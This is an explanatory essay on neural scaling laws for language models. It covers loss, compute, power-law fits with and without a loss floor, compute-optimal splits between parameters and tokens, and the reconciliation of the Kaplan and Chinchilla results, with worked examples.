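# Why a straight line on a log-log plot makes capability improvement predictable before training

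## Loss, compute and the argument for predictability

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. For large language models, the best-known laws relate a model's error in predicting text to the amount of arithmetic used in training. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, this relation is close to a straight line over many powers of ten. Developers fit the line to results from small models and extend it to estimate a large model's error before training it.

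They want that estimate because a very large training run is hard to repeat. When OpenAI's researchers built GPT-3, their large model of 2020, they tried to remove from the training text every passage that also occurred in the tests they planned to use. They then discovered that a bug had made the filter fail on long documents such as books. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that retraining on corrected data would have cost too much, so they left GPT-3 as it was. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) treats the difficulty as general, saying that extensive tuning of a particular model is not feasible at that size. A team cannot train the full model at five different settings and keep the best one, so OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error from much smaller runs.

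In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for the research institute Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent about 12% and 23% of their research computing budgets on final runs. Developers already pay for many small runs, so it matters how much they can learn from those runs about the large one.

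### Loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports about 1.4 tokens per word in its web text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to give more probability to the tokens that come next in a vast body of text.

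The usual measure of success at this task is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of a model that is given the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss on the next token is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, or 2.53, if it continues with "that". These losses are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The loss is zero if the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

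A model's loss is the average of these penalties over a large text held out of its training data. Some people instead quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that on average the model does as well as if it had to pick evenly among seven or eight tokens at each step. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats and a perplexity of 50,257.

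Small differences in loss matter more than they appear to. A drop of 0.1 nats means that the probability of the correct token has risen by a geometric average of about 10% across the test text. Loss also depends on how the text is split into tokens and on which test text is used, so two losses are comparable only if both are the same.

### Compute

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The size of a model, N, is its number of parameters. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers.

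These three quantities are linked by a rule of thumb that Kaplan and colleagues derived by counting. When the model computes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Hence:

C ≈ 6ND

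The count is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) from N. They also ignore some computation that grows with the length of the input text, which is small unless the text is very long compared with the width of the network.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹, or 1.2 × 10²², FLOP. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars using the processor's peak speed, the fraction of that speed achieved in training, and the hourly rent. Their reference processor peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of the peak and that rent is $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, the run takes about 13,500 processor-hours and costs about $27,000.

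Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by 100 gives a model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of compute. Under the same assumptions, training would cost about $270 million and take 50,000 processors about 16 weeks. Runs of roughly this size exist. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in its summary of known ones, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

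Forecasters call the smaller run the pilot run, the larger one the target run, and the ratio of their compute, here 10,000, the extrapolation factor. Both runs have to follow the same recipe, a set of fixed rules for the data, the architecture, the training algorithm and the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into one update).

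### Logarithmic axes

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal differences. If the target run is at the end of a one-metre axis, the pilot run is a tenth of a millimetre from zero, and all the smaller pilots fall within that tenth of a millimetre.

A logarithmic axis places each number according to its logarithm, so equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 10²² to 10²³ is as long as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and a doubling covers about 30% of such a step. On this axis, the pilot and the target are four steps apart, with room for smaller pilots on the left. A log-log plot uses a logarithmic scale on both axes. If every tenfold increase in compute multiplies some quantity by 0.9, equal steps to the right produce equal steps down, so the points lie on a straight line. Such a relation is a power law, and its exponent is the slope of the line.

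A log-log plot makes extrapolation look easy. Four factors of ten cover a short distance on the page, but they separate a $27,000 experiment from a $270 million one.

### From learning curves to scaling laws

The method is older than large language models. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used it to decide which of many candidate classifiers to train on a full database. They modelled the test error as a floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of the number of training examples, and they read the constants off straight lines on log-log axes. In one case they had trained a new network for handwritten digits on up to 12,000 examples and had to decide whether to train it for three weeks on 60,000. From three data points they predicted an error less than half that of the older network, and the full run agreed well with the prediction. In *Deep Learning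 Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues used roughly 50 years of processor time to test translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found power laws in all four. The exponents mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35, however, where theory had led them to expect −0.5 or −1, so a developer has to measure the slope on real runs rather than take it from theory.

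Both groups studied how adding data would improve results. Kaplan and colleagues studied the effects of parameters, data and compute for the Transformer, the network design that most large language models use, and some of their trends spanned more than seven powers of ten. Their compute law is the one that applies to a budget, because the money pays for compute. They fitted it without a lower limit on loss, although they noted that loss must level off somewhere because language is never fully predictable. They also admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, and that without one it is difficult to say when the laws can be trusted.

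### The argument

The case for predicting a model's capability before training it has four premises:

1. Well-tuned runs of one recipe have a loss equal to a floor plus a power of compute: L(C) = E + A · C^(−α), where E is the floor and A and α are positive constants.
2. Pilot runs fix these constants closely enough.
3. The same constants hold at the scale of the target run.
4. The capability of interest is a known function of loss.

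Therefore developers can predict the improvement in that capability before they train the target model.

Premises 1 to 3 support a forecast of loss. Only premise 4 extends that forecast to capability, and someone can accept the first three premises without accepting the fourth.

"Well-tuned" matters in premise 1 because the formula describes the lowest loss a recipe can reach at each budget, and a poorly tuned run will land above the curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that in small models the law becomes visible only after a more thorough hyperparameter search than most researchers ever attempt.

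Premises 2 and 3 can fail for different reasons. Premise 2 can fail through measurement error, because a team estimates three constants from a limited number of noisy runs. Small errors in the fit can grow as the team extrapolates further. If the fit is exact at the largest pilot but the exponent is off by 0.005, the predicted excess loss (the part above the floor) will be off by about 5% at 10,000 times that pilot's compute. More pilots, or larger ones, can shrink that error. Premise 3 can fail because the curve could bend at scales where nobody has trained a model yet. Even a perfect measurement of the curve over the pilot range would not rule this out.

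Premise 4 introduces a different kind of quantity, capability. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can, for instance, debug a program. Developers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that smooth progress in loss might hide apparently qualitative changes in ability, much as the smooth growth of an economy doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, scores on some tasks keep rising, others level off, and a few get worse. Two models can also have the same average loss but quite different losses on individual tokens.

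Other evidence, however, suggests that capability is a function of loss when the pretraining data is fixed. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities at equal loss, even if they differ in size and architecture. But premise 4 requires a *known* function, and Lourie and colleagues grant that the capabilities at a given loss can be hard to know in advance. The target run should reach a lower loss than any model the team has trained on that data, so the team has no score on record at that loss. Even with an accurate forecast of the loss, it would still have to guess the MMLU score.

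## What a straight line on log-log axes says

The first premise of the argument describes loss as a floor plus a power of compute. It is easier to start without the floor, as Kaplan and colleagues did in 2020:

L = A · C^(−α)

Taking the logarithm of both sides turns the multiplication into an addition and the power into a multiplication:

log L = log A − α log C

A log-log plot has x = log C on the horizontal axis and y = log L on the vertical axis. The equation becomes y = log A − αx, a straight line whose slope is the exponent, −α. Multiplying the compute by k therefore multiplies the loss by k^(−α), whatever the starting compute.

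The constant A sets the height of the line, and it depends partly on how people measure loss. Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of vocabulary to multiply all losses by roughly the same factor, which would move the line up or down on a log-log plot without changing its slope. They also trained models on one collection of web text and tested them on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. The losses on these texts formed nearly parallel lines when plotted against model size.

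### The price of a lower loss

If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, an 11% cut. A model family that starts at 3.00 nats would reach 2.67 after the first tenfold increase, 2.38 after the second and 2.12 after the third. The first drop, of 0.33 nats, raises the probability of the correct token by a geometric average of 39%. But each step lowers the loss by less than the one before and takes ten times as much compute.

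To halve the loss, a developer must multiply compute by a factor k for which k^(−α) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/α). With α = 0.05, that is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. At the same price per FLOP, a run with half the loss of the $27,000 pilot run described earlier would cost about $28 billion. Cutting the loss by 5% takes 2.8 times the compute, and cutting it by 10% takes 8.2 times.

A developer who trusts the line can predict how much compute it will take to reduce the loss by the next 11%, and that the 11% after that will take a training run ten times larger. The compute required is very sensitive to the exponent. If α were 0.10 instead of 0.05, halving the loss would take about a thousand times the compute instead of a million times.

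### The exponents of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate laws for parameters, data and compute. The last two columns below follow from their exponents by arithmetic.

| What increases | Conditions | Exponent | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | ample data, training to convergence | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | large model, training stopped when test loss stops falling | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
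| Compute | best model size, small batches | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| Compute | best model size, fixed batch size | 0.057 | 12% | about 190,000 times |

The compute exponents are the smallest because additional compute has to be split between larger models and longer training. Ten times the compute isn't enough to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens. Of the two compute laws, Kaplan and colleagues recommended the one with exponent 0.050 for extrapolation, because the other comes from training at a fixed batch size, which wastes an amount of compute that changes with scale.

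"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" covers models from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The compute law held over about eight powers of ten. The one visible flaw was a lump near 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the best network changes from one layer to two, and the fit excludes one-layer networks. The paper reports no sign of the line bending at the upper end.

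These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The largest model in the study was less than 1/500 the size of a trillion-parameter model, and the exponents change a good deal when the formula includes a floor.

### Straight lines on other axes

Readers often confuse a power law with two other simple curves that look straight on semi-log plots, where only one axis is logarithmic. In the exponential, L = A · e^(−kC), adding a fixed amount of compute multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, so the curve is straight when only the loss axis is logarithmic. In the logarithmic law, L = p − q log C, multiplying compute by a fixed factor subtracts a fixed amount from the loss, so the curve is straight when only the compute axis is logarithmic.

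The three curves make very different forecasts. In the table, all of them agree at 10²² and 10²³ FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | Power law | Logarithmic law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10²³ | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.38 | 2.35 | 0.85 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.12 | 2.02 | 0.00001 |

An experiment can easily rule out the exponential, but the logarithmic law is much harder to exclude, although it must be wrong eventually because it would take the loss below zero. It differs from the power law by only 0.035 nats at a factor of 100 from the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by about 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in random seed, so a few noisy runs over a narrow range would look about equally straight on either kind of graph.

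METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, plots the time horizon of successive models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The graph has a logarithmic vertical axis but a linear horizontal axis showing dates, so a straight line means exponential growth over time. That doesn't establish that the horizon follows a power law in compute, or that the trend would continue if compute stopped growing.

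Converting a scaling law in compute into a trend over time requires an assumption about how fast compute grows. With α = 0.05, loss would fall by 7.7% a year if compute grew fivefold each year, but under the same law it would fall by only 3.4% a year if compute doubled each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a similar conversion for time horizons. It takes the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth in OpenAI's models and multiplies it by the compute growth implied by OpenAI's projections of its compute spending. In that forecast, slower compute growth delays every milestone, with longer delays for longer tasks. A trend over time also includes any improvement in training methods between models, whereas a scaling law for one recipe holds the methods fixed.

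### The loss floor

A power law without a floor predicts that loss will fall towards zero, which is impossible because text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues' compute law reaches 1 nat per token at about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP and keeps falling. They noticed that at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, it already predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed for the amount of text such a run would use. The two laws crossed at about 1.7 nats per token, and they conjectured that this might be a rough estimate of how unpredictable the text is.

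They also gave a simple reason to measure loss from a floor. Suppose someone adds random tokens to every passage. No model can predict these tokens, so they raise every model's loss by about the same amount, and the improvement from a better model becomes a smaller percentage of the total. The models are no worse at predicting the original text. The loss above this noise would be a more meaningful measure, and a small decrease in it might represent a large gain in quality.

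With the floor E restored, the law and its logarithmic form are:

L = E + A · C^(−α)

log(L − E) = log A − α log C

The quantity on the left is the logarithm of the excess loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that excess loss has a constant slope on log-log axes over an interval if and only if it follows a power law there. The paper limits the claim to an interval because a model with very little data does no better than a best guess, so the curve starts with a plateau before the power law begins.

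The total loss follows a curve. Differentiating the law shows that the slope of total loss on log-log axes is:

−α × (L − E) / L

The slope at any point is the true exponent multiplied by the fraction of the loss that lies above the floor. When almost all the loss is above the floor, the slope is close to −α. As training brings the loss closer to the floor, that fraction shrinks and the line flattens. Someone who fits a straight line to total loss will therefore measure an exponent that is too small and assume it is constant when it is falling.

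An invented example shows how hard this is to see. Suppose the true law for loss is L = 1.7 + 1.5 x^(−0.15), where x is compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP. A team does four pilot runs, at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of loss and compute.

| x | True loss | Excess loss | Fitted line | True minus fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 1.50 | 3.16 | +0.04 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 1.06 | 2.80 | −0.04 |
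| 100 | 2.45 | 0.75 | 2.48 | −0.03 |
| 1,000 | 2.23 | 0.53 | 2.20 | +0.03 |
| 100,000 (target) | 1.97 | 0.27 | 1.73 | +0.23 |

The fit looks excellent, with an R-squared (the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for) of 0.99. But the fitted exponent is 0.052, about a third of the true 0.15, and the forecast at x = 100,000 is 1.73 nats, where the true loss is 1.97. Under the true law, reaching 1.73 would take about a million times the target run's compute. The fitted line drops below 1.7, a loss that no amount of compute can reach, with only about 45% more compute than the target run.

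The same thing happens with real models. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* takes models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, fits curves to their loss on held-out mathematical text, and compares the forecasts with runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. It includes a straight log-log fit for comparison but warns that this fit, which has no floor, predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, measured how leaving out the floor changes the exponent. They fitted loss against the number of parameters, with and without a floor, for six models from Pythia, a public family of language models of different sizes. All six were trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor cut the exponent nearly in half and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. They warn that in practice the omission can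 understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. The plot of total loss should therefore bend, they argue, rather than form a straight line.

The floor also helps explain why two influential studies found different compute exponents. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling study known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained. Its formula includes a floor and gives an exponent of 0.155 with the published constants, or 0.178 with constants from a later re-analysis. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.057 at fixed batch size. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used. They left out the embedding parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues had, and fitted a line without a floor, which roughly recovered the smaller exponent. The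 missing floor, the small models and the way of counting parameters all contributed to the gap.

The two exponents apply to different quantities, so an exponent three times as large does not mean progress is three times as fast. In the invented example, 100 times the compute halves the excess loss, from 1.50 to 0.75, but reduces the total loss by only 23%, from 3.20 to 2.45. The total loss cannot be halved, because 1.60 is below the floor of 1.70.

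### How far straightness is evidence for a power law

The invented team's R-squared of 0.99 is weak evidence because several wrong curves would score nearly as well. If the team had plotted the same four losses on a semi-log graph and fitted a logarithmic law, R-squared would have been 0.98, with a forecast of 1.54 nats at the target. R-squared is high in both cases because the loss falls steadily. Any line that slopes downwards accounts for most of the variation, but the forecast depends on the small part the line leaves unexplained.

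A wider range of compute makes a bend easier to detect, but R-squared can stay high even then. A straight line fitted to six runs on the invented curve, from x = 1 to x = 100,000, would still have an R-squared of 0.97. The fitted exponent is a better indicator. It would drop from 0.052 with the first four runs to 0.042 with all six, and an exponent that depends on which runs are in the fit is a sign that the curve is bending. A team can check for a bend without training anything new by fitting the lower and upper halves of its data separately. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) did this with checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. The later half had a smaller slope in every comparison, although each half covered only about a factor of two in training. The paper concludes that a high R-squared over the full window does not establish a constant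 exponent.

The residuals, the differences between the measured and fitted losses, also help show whether the relationship is really a straight line. Random error should scatter them above and below the line in no particular order. In the invented example they run plus, minus, minus, plus, which is the pattern produced by fitting a straight line to a curve that sags in the middle. Each residual is 0.03 or 0.04 nats in size, only about twice the variation that Kaplan and colleagues saw between random seeds, so a team with four runs could easily mistake the pattern for noise. It would be much clearer with twenty runs over the same range.

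*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) reports that, for several groups of models, the standard formula with a floor left residuals that curved as model size increased. The researchers added a term for the curvature, and the remaining errors were then about as large as the variation they would expect between repeated runs. It made sense to stop there, because a formula with errors smaller than that variation is fitting noise.

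A small residual also means little until someone has tried other curves. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponentials, allowing both to level off at a floor. For loss against training tokens, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller in every case they studied. For loss against parameters, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. This is good evidence against the exponential but much weaker evidence for a single power law, because an exponential flattens so abruptly that many slowly falling curves would fit better.

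More serious alternatives to a power law look like one over the range measured so far. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and described their losses with a floor plus two power terms. The steeper term in such a formula matters most at first and the shallower one later, so even the loss above the floor curves on log-log axes. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) assumes that the Chinchilla formula is correct and describes the evidence for it as substantial, but lists several published alternatives, including some that AI agents discovered.

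A more flexible formula with two power terms has five constants instead of three, so it will follow noisy pilot runs more closely whether or not it forecasts better. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, recommends judging a law by its predictions for runs left out of the fit, at the scale where the decision will be made. Zhao also regards any fitted power law as a local description of one experimental setup, and notes that an error in the floor can distort the exponent.

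A nearly straight plot of total loss therefore shows only that loss falls smoothly with compute and that extending the line gives a fair estimate a short way past the last pilot run. Concluding that excess loss follows a single power law requires data over a wide range of compute, an exponent that stays the same across that range, residuals without a pattern, and a better fit than plausible alternatives.

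### What the floor means

The usual interpretation of the floor comes from information theory. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "all" 70% of the time and "the" 30% of the time. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61 nats. This number is the entropy of the next word, and no model can have a lower average loss. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats. The extra 0.08 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

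The same split applies to any text with definite probabilities. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that expected loss exactly equals the entropy of the next token given the context, plus the average divergence. Only the divergence depends on the model. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) adds that if training succeeds, the divergence goes to zero and the loss converges to the entropy rate of the text, which is its average entropy per token. On this view, E is a property of the text, and excess loss measures what the model has not yet learned about it.

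The identity guarantees that a lower limit exists, but the constant in a fitted curve may not equal it. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) equated its fitted floors with entropy only "under plausible assumptions" about what happens with infinite data and compute. A particular recipe might stop improving before its loss reaches the entropy. For example, a model that can read only the previous 100 tokens cannot use a clue from 500 tokens earlier, so its best possible loss may be higher than that of a model with a longer context.

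Fitted values of the floor, E, vary, and estimating it from pilot runs is a difficult statistical problem. Pearce and Song list two values from analyses of the same Chinchilla runs, 1.693 nats in the original and 1.817 in the re-analysis. Barkeshli and colleagues estimated a floor of 3.18 nats for educational web text from small Transformers, while a fit with another formula to a two-layer model gave 2.80. Differences in text and tokenisation prevent a direct comparison with the Chinchilla values, but 3.18 and 2.80 are for the same kind of text and can hardly both be its entropy. Barkeshli and colleagues also make the more basic objection that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generating formula to supply the probabilities.

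A fit can need an unexpected floor, as one case outside language modelling shows. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied networks that compress a language model's internal activity into a small number of active features and then reconstruct it. The researchers expected no floor, because a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly, but the fit was substantially worse without one. They do not fully understand why. They suspect that the activity mixes parts with different amounts of structure, and that reconstruction of the least structured parts improves very slowly. When they trained autoencoders on random noise, the exponent was only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on real activity from a small language model.

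A component with an exponent of 0.04 shrinks by only 9% when the resource grows tenfold, so a constant can approximate it over a limited range. If the same were true of language models, part of the fitted floor would be excess loss that falls too slowly to detect in the pilot runs, and a very large model could end up below E. The forecast loss would then be too high, the opposite of the invented team's error.

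## Which training runs lie on the line

Researchers call the curve in the first premise the compute-optimal frontier. It shows the lowest loss at each compute budget. A run can land above it because its model is the wrong size for the budget or its learning rate is poor, so a forecast from the frontier holds only if the team follows the same recipe for the target run and tunes that run as well as the pilots.

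### Splitting compute between parameters and tokens

The rule C ≈ 6ND leaves a choice open. With 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, a team can train 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 1 billion on 2 trillion, or 100 billion on 20 billion. Comparing these options takes a law with two variables. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one to runs of more than 400 models:

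L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the floor, as before. A/N^a is the excess loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the excess loss from training on a limited number of tokens. (This A is not the A of the compute law.) N alone can represent the network because the network's shape has little effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size.

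At a fixed budget, D = C/(6N), so the excess loss is:

L − E = A · N^(−a) + B · (6N/C)^b

As the model grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives the condition:

a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

At the best split, then, the parameter term and the data term are in the ratio b to a, whatever the budget. Solving for N and D gives two power laws:

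N = G · (C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

Putting this N into A/N^a gives a term that falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)). The data term is a fixed multiple of it and falls at the same rate, so the total does too:

L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

This is the compute law of the first premise, with α = ab/(a+b).

Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, although *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later re-estimated these constants. The published exponents give α = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about 0.154. Pearce and Song list less rounded exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, which give the 0.155 quoted earlier. At α = 0.155, ten times the compute cuts the excess loss by 30%, and halving the excess loss takes about 88 times the compute.

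The formula also estimates how much a bad split of compute between model size and training data raises the loss. DeepMind trained one model, Gopher, before this study and another, Chinchilla, afterwards, with roughly the same compute. The losses below are calculated with the less rounded constants.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
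| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.920 |
| The formula's best split | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.918 |

Gopher's data term is about four times its parameter term, so more parameters could hardly have lowered its loss. Although the gap is only 0.05 nats, the same formula implies that a run on the frontier would reach Gopher's loss with about a third of the compute Gopher used. The prediction also held up on benchmarks such as MMLU, where Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

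### Finding the frontier with an IsoFLOP sweep

A team can also locate the frontier without assuming a formula for L(N, D). The usual method is an IsoFLOP sweep, in which groups of runs share the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues did it as follows:

1. They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.
2. At each budget they trained models of several sizes, up to 16 billion parameters. The size of each model determined how many tokens it could have.
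3. They matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, because a run that stops while its learning rate is still high ends with an unnecessarily high loss.
4. They plotted final loss against model size for each budget, which gave a valley, and fitted a parabola to find its lowest point.
5. They plotted the best sizes against compute on log-log axes, fitted a straight line and extended it to larger budgets.

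The losses at the bottoms of the valleys trace the frontier itself. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the two-variable formula predicts this valley:

| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 billion | 301 billion | 0.44 | 0.22 | 2.353 |
| 1.1 billion | 151 billion | 0.35 | 0.27 | 2.309 |
| 2.2 billion | 75 billion | 0.27 | 0.33 | 2.295 |
| 4.4 billion | 38 billion | 0.22 | 0.40 | 2.309 |
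| 8.9 billion | 19 billion | 0.17 | 0.49 | 2.350 |

Loss is nearly flat around the best model size. A model twice or half that size has a loss only 0.014 nats higher, which is less than the 0.02 nats of variation between random seeds. A team therefore needs to train models much smaller and much larger than the best size to find the minimum. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) shows the same flatness in models trained on chemical data. The best ratio of tokens to parameters fell from about 80 at the smallest budget to between 3 and 4 at the largest, yet training every model at 20 tokens per parameter kept the loss within 1% of the best.

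This flatness makes the loss at the frontier much easier to forecast than the best model size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best size in three ways. It grew as C^0.49 in the IsoFLOP sweep, as C^0.50 in a fit to the lowest points of many training curves, and as C^0.46 according to the formula. At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the training-curve method gives a best size of 67 billion parameters and the formula gives 40 billion. The first matches the familiar rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, while the second implies about 59. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best size falls below a power law at high compute, so even smaller models might be best for very large budgets.

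### Two straight lines with opposite advice

In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute, so most of any new compute should go into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should each grow as about C^0.5.

The two laws differ modestly for a tenfold increase in compute, but greatly for a 10,000-fold increase. Suppose a team scales up the earlier pilot run, which had 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, by a factor of 10,000 in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents lead to a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues' to 8.3 trillion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. If the two-variable formula is right, the larger model's final loss would be about 0.04 nats higher, and a frontier run could reach that loss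 with about a ninth of the compute. Most of the $270 million estimated earlier for the target run would therefore be wasted.

Developers acted on the older law, which influenced the size of GPT-3. That model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters and was trained on only 270 billion tokens. To compare the two laws directly, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size their own analysis recommended, and the other had 4.74 billion, close to the size recommended by Kaplan and colleagues' analysis. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

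The cause took two more years to establish. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then changed the method one step at a time. They used over 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, a web collection called RefinedWeb, the exponent for model size moved as follows:

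| Method | Exponent | R-squared | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' set-up | 0.835 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
| With the last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| With a shorter warm-up as well | 0.602 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| With learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
| With a tuned optimiser and no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

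Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Porian and colleagues' models, this omission understates compute by about 10% for the largest and about 90% for the smallest, so it distorts the slope of the line as well as its height.

During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Kaplan and colleagues fixed warm-up at 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Small models would ideally have finished training by then, but they had to continue past the warm-up to do well. This made long training look best at small compute budgets and exaggerated how fast model size should grow with compute. Their batch size of half a million tokens had a similar effect, because it gave a small model only a few hundred updates.

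Hoffmann and colleagues believed that Kaplan and colleagues' mistake was to use the same learning-rate decay schedule for runs of every length. But matching the schedule to each run's length moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues recovered 0.50 with a learning rate that stayed constant after warm-up. Decaying the learning rate did clearly lower the loss, though.

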